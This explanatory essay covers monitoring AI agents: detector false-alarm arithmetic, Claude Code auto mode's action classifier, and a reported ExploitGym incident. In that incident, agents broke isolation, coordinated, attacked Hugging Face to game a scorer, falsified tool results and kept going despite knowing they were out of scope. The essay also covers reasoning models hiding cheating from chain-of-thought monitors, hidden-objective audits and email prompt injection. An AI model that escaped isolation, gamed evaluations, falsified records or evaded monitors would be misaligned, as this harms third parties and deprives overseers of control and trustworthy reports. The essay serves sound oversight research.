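Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is misdirected, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, it raises 95 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alerts are correct. For half to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent.

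By the same formula, if AlignmentCheck kept its AgentDojo error rates but only 1 run in 1,000 were misdirected, the share of its alerts that are correct would drop from 96 to about 7 per cent. For the Intent Profile, it would drop from 76 to about 1 per cent, and for the most precise version of DeAction, from 90 to about 1 per cent. These estimates may be too pessimistic for the two AgentDojo monitors. A failed attack probably looks more suspicious than a routine job, so false alarms could be rarer in practice, but only tests on ordinary work can settle that.

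### A detector in daily use

Anthropic has tested this kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues surveyed products including Claude Code and found none that checks each action against the user's prompt, but Claude Code now has a mode that does something very similar. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules allow safe actions, such as reading a file. A language model compares the remaining actions with the user's messages and a list of dangerous operations. It first makes a quick, cautious judgement, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

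On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the detector wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. If 1 action in 1,000 were misdirected, about 17 per cent of its alerts would be correct, compared with 2 per cent in the example. False alarms are also less disruptive here, because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the job without anyone investigating.

The detector missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as authorising it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

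*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account on besthub.dev, reports that an outside test found a miss rate of 81 per cent. The test deliberately varied how specific the user's request was, so its rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, though it may reflect the same weakness.

People did much worse than the detector in a later company study. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the detector blocked 89 per cent of them. The study also measured approval fatigue directly, for which Wang and colleagues had only indirect evidence. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers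 weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual. The experiment also tested whether the detector recognises clear danger, which is easier than recognising that a normal-looking command isn't what the user asked for.

Anthropic also tried the detector without the user's messages, so that it saw only the agent's actions. This version missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In this product, then, stated intent mainly helps the detector decide what to allow, while the detector catches dangerous actions mostly through its rules about dangerous operations.

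Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the detector, in case the agent talks it into a bad decision. AlignmentCheck instead examines the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent's goal has changed.

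## Whether an agent's reasoning shows what it was trying to do

An agent's chain of thought, which it writes before acting, could in principle show what the agent was trying to do when its actions alone don't. Anthropic and Meta differ on how far to trust this reasoning, so they made opposite choices about showing it to a detector.

An agent's operator can collect evidence that human suspects don't leave. The operator can store the agent's chain of thought beside a log of every command. An operator with access to the model can also examine its internals, the numbers it computes to produce each word. The operator can also restart a copy of the agent from an earlier point, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently.

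Jeff Pollard of Forrester calls the reasoning trace "the new stack trace". When a program fails, the system running it automatically lists the function calls that were in progress, and programmers use this list, the stack trace, to find the fault. A reasoning trace is less reliable because the model writes it, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the computation that chose the action.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

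In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

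Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact what they published. It also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so readers can check only a little of the evidence. OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

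About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't run because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They therefore couldn't do the most informative kind of test, such as telling a fresh copy of an agent how the benchmark was really scored and seeing whether it still joined the attack.

The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its analysis didn't make clear that an agent's innocent label for a malicious submission was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but weren't confident they would have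 caught them.

The record wasn't entirely reliable either. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool results that agents had falsified. The investigators described the falsifications they found as small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. A chain of hashes like the one in McCann's ledger wouldn't have helped, because it protects entries from later changes, and these entries were already false when the system recorded them.

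### The motive they inferred

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises can't be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these exercises soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they hadn't earned, so they began looking for ways to fool it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that the agents seemed to want information about the scorer more than answer keys.

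The main numerical evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons each agent gave in its reasoning, and an agent could have more than one label.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
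| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

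The agents' reasoning was most useful for showing what they believed. OpenAI ran no check of the kind they feared, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An auditor who understood the benchmark but saw only the agents' actions would have found the attack pointless as a way to pass. The chains of thought explain the attack because they record the agents' false belief that such a check existed, which made the attack seem worthwhile.

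### Other explanations for the same record

Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* gives the simpler explanation that the models broke in to retrieve ExploitGym solutions. This is consistent with the table, in which 89 agents mentioned solutions or other agents' records. A record of a successful attempt could have supplied an answer or shown how the scorer treats answers, and an agent might have wanted it for both reasons. Many agents had no definite plan and, according to METR, often just hoped to find something interesting to share with the others.

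Some agents may have been doing what other agents told them. A quarter of the sample mentioned an assignment, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and described this in their reasoning as helping their peers. Wanting to pass their own tests doesn't explain that behaviour very well.

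These explanations are compatible, because an agent can follow an assignment, hope to help its peers and want to pass all at once. They also don't explain why the models had these inclinations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how METR distinguishes an agent's reasoning during an incident from the part of its training that produced the behaviour. The July investigation didn't cover training.

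Forrester and OpenAI disagree about whether the agents were pursuing their assigned goal. Forrester writes that such models cause harm while pursuing the goal their operators assigned, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. They seem to mean different things by "goal". The agents were pursuing a passing score, but their instructions told them to earn it by using one particular weakness in the target program. Reading the transcripts more closely wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as the assignment.

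### Whether the motive changed the response

Hugging Face had to shut the agents out whatever they were trying to do, because its systems had been compromised. It did so on 13 July, more than six weeks before METR published its findings, and it had no access to the agents' reasoning because they belonged to another company. Pollard suggests that security teams may now have to choose between responding to an incident and filing a ticket to correct an agent's behaviour, but Hugging Face did not have that choice.

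The agents' reasoning might have helped OpenAI stop the attack earlier. METR found strong evidence that agents often acknowledged in writing that they were doing something unintended. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A monitor that flagged such statements could have raised an alarm without working out the agent's motive. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

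Motive matters more for repair. If the agents wanted answer keys, the obvious repair is to protect the keys. If they were trying to get past an imagined scorer, it makes more sense to remove the impossible exercises, tell agents how scoring works and give them an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done. Both cases also require better isolation. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so it doesn't show how much the inferred motive influenced them.

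The most important question for assigning blame was whether a person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The answer was in the prompts, which contained ExploitGym exercises, so nobody had to interpret a chain of thought to find the stated intent. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI is responsible for running the test regardless of whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer.

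The agents' awareness that they were out of bounds is still evidence about the models. Better instructions would probably correct a misunderstanding of the rules, but they may do much less for agents that understand the rules and carry on. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did so.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives an answer

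All of this assumes that the chains of thought were roughly true. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged that influence in its chain of thought.

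"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports that when models used a hint to answer a question, their reasoning usually didn't mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the hint involved unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41 and 19 per cent. The researchers also trained models in six settings where they could earn reward by cheating. The models learned to cheat on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

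These figures make an admission much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a hint did or didn't influence an answer. Suppose also that the reasoning mentions the hint as a factor 25 per cent of the time when it did, and 1 per cent of the time when it didn't. Then

*P*(influenced | mentioned) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 96%

*P*(influenced | not mentioned) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 43%

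A mention is almost conclusive evidence, but the absence of one only lowers the probability from 50 to 43 per cent. So METR has good evidence that the agents were interested in the scorer, because they wrote about it constantly and had little reason to invent plans that would disqualify them. Its finding that they rarely reasoned about deceiving humans is weaker, because it depends on what they didn't write.

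The Hugging Face agents were far more open about cheating than the models in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that a model can pick a multiple-choice answer without writing down why, but can't easily run a several-day project that way. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, models could hide their intentions only with substantial help.

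Even an incomplete record of an agent's reasoning can help catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of its cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and suggests this may be one reason the agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning.

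In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can adjust their reasoning on request, such as by avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent when the instruction applied to its final answer. A model that can't control the wording of its reasoning would presumably also struggle to fake a motive there. This limitation may not last, however, and OpenAI has said GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor.

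### Finding an objective that a model conceals

Investigators can also look for a model's hidden aims. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model such an aim and challenged four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that developers often use to score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

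Four teams knew that something was wrong with a model and had three days to find out what. Three of them had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the model's objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. One failure is also little evidence that conversation alone can't work.

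Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, later automated the search by having AI investigators examine the same model. A single investigator identified the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its AI investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model in varied ways, and tools for examining the model's internals helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so no single detection rate would apply to a new case.

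These audits had two advantages over the Hugging Face investigation. The auditors could experiment on a working model, and someone who knew the right answer could check theirs. Nobody can check METR's account of 700 agents this way. Like the fourth team, a deployed agent's user often has access to the model's replies but not to its weights or training data.

### The semantic intent gap

Even a complete and honest chain of thought may leave out whose aim the agent was pursuing. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) discusses this problem for systems that prove an agent's identity cryptographically. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area where a program can run without interference from the rest of the computer. Through remote attestation, the processor can prove to an outsider that the program is the expected one and is unaltered.

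Suppose a company uses this to protect an email agent. The proof depends on a fingerprint of the agent's software:

*m* = *H*(code, model weights)

If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential files, the agent may obey it. The email doesn't change the agent's code or weights, so the fingerprint *m* stays the same and the proof is still valid. Including the email in the fingerprint would show that the agent had read it, but not whether the agent took it as information or as an order.

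Otsuka and colleagues call this the semantic intent gap, and say that inferring sound reasoning from correct cryptography is a category error. Proof that the agent had permission to read the files doesn't help, because it did have permission. They also consider SVIP, a method that uses a model's internal states to show that a particular model produced an output. A hijacked model passes this test because it is still the same model. Rules that check behaviour at runtime can block specific actions but don't show what led to them. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that cryptography can ever prove intent, and suggest that people may have to review the most important decisions.

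Suppose an attacker puts an instruction to forward files in an email that an agent reads. Calling the agent's intent malicious seems wrong if it mistook the instruction for its user's. It could then truthfully write in its chain of thought that it was forwarding the files because it believed its user wanted them sent. To discover the hijacking, an investigator would have to trace that belief back to the email. The investigator can use attestation to identify which software was running, and so which model to test afterwards.
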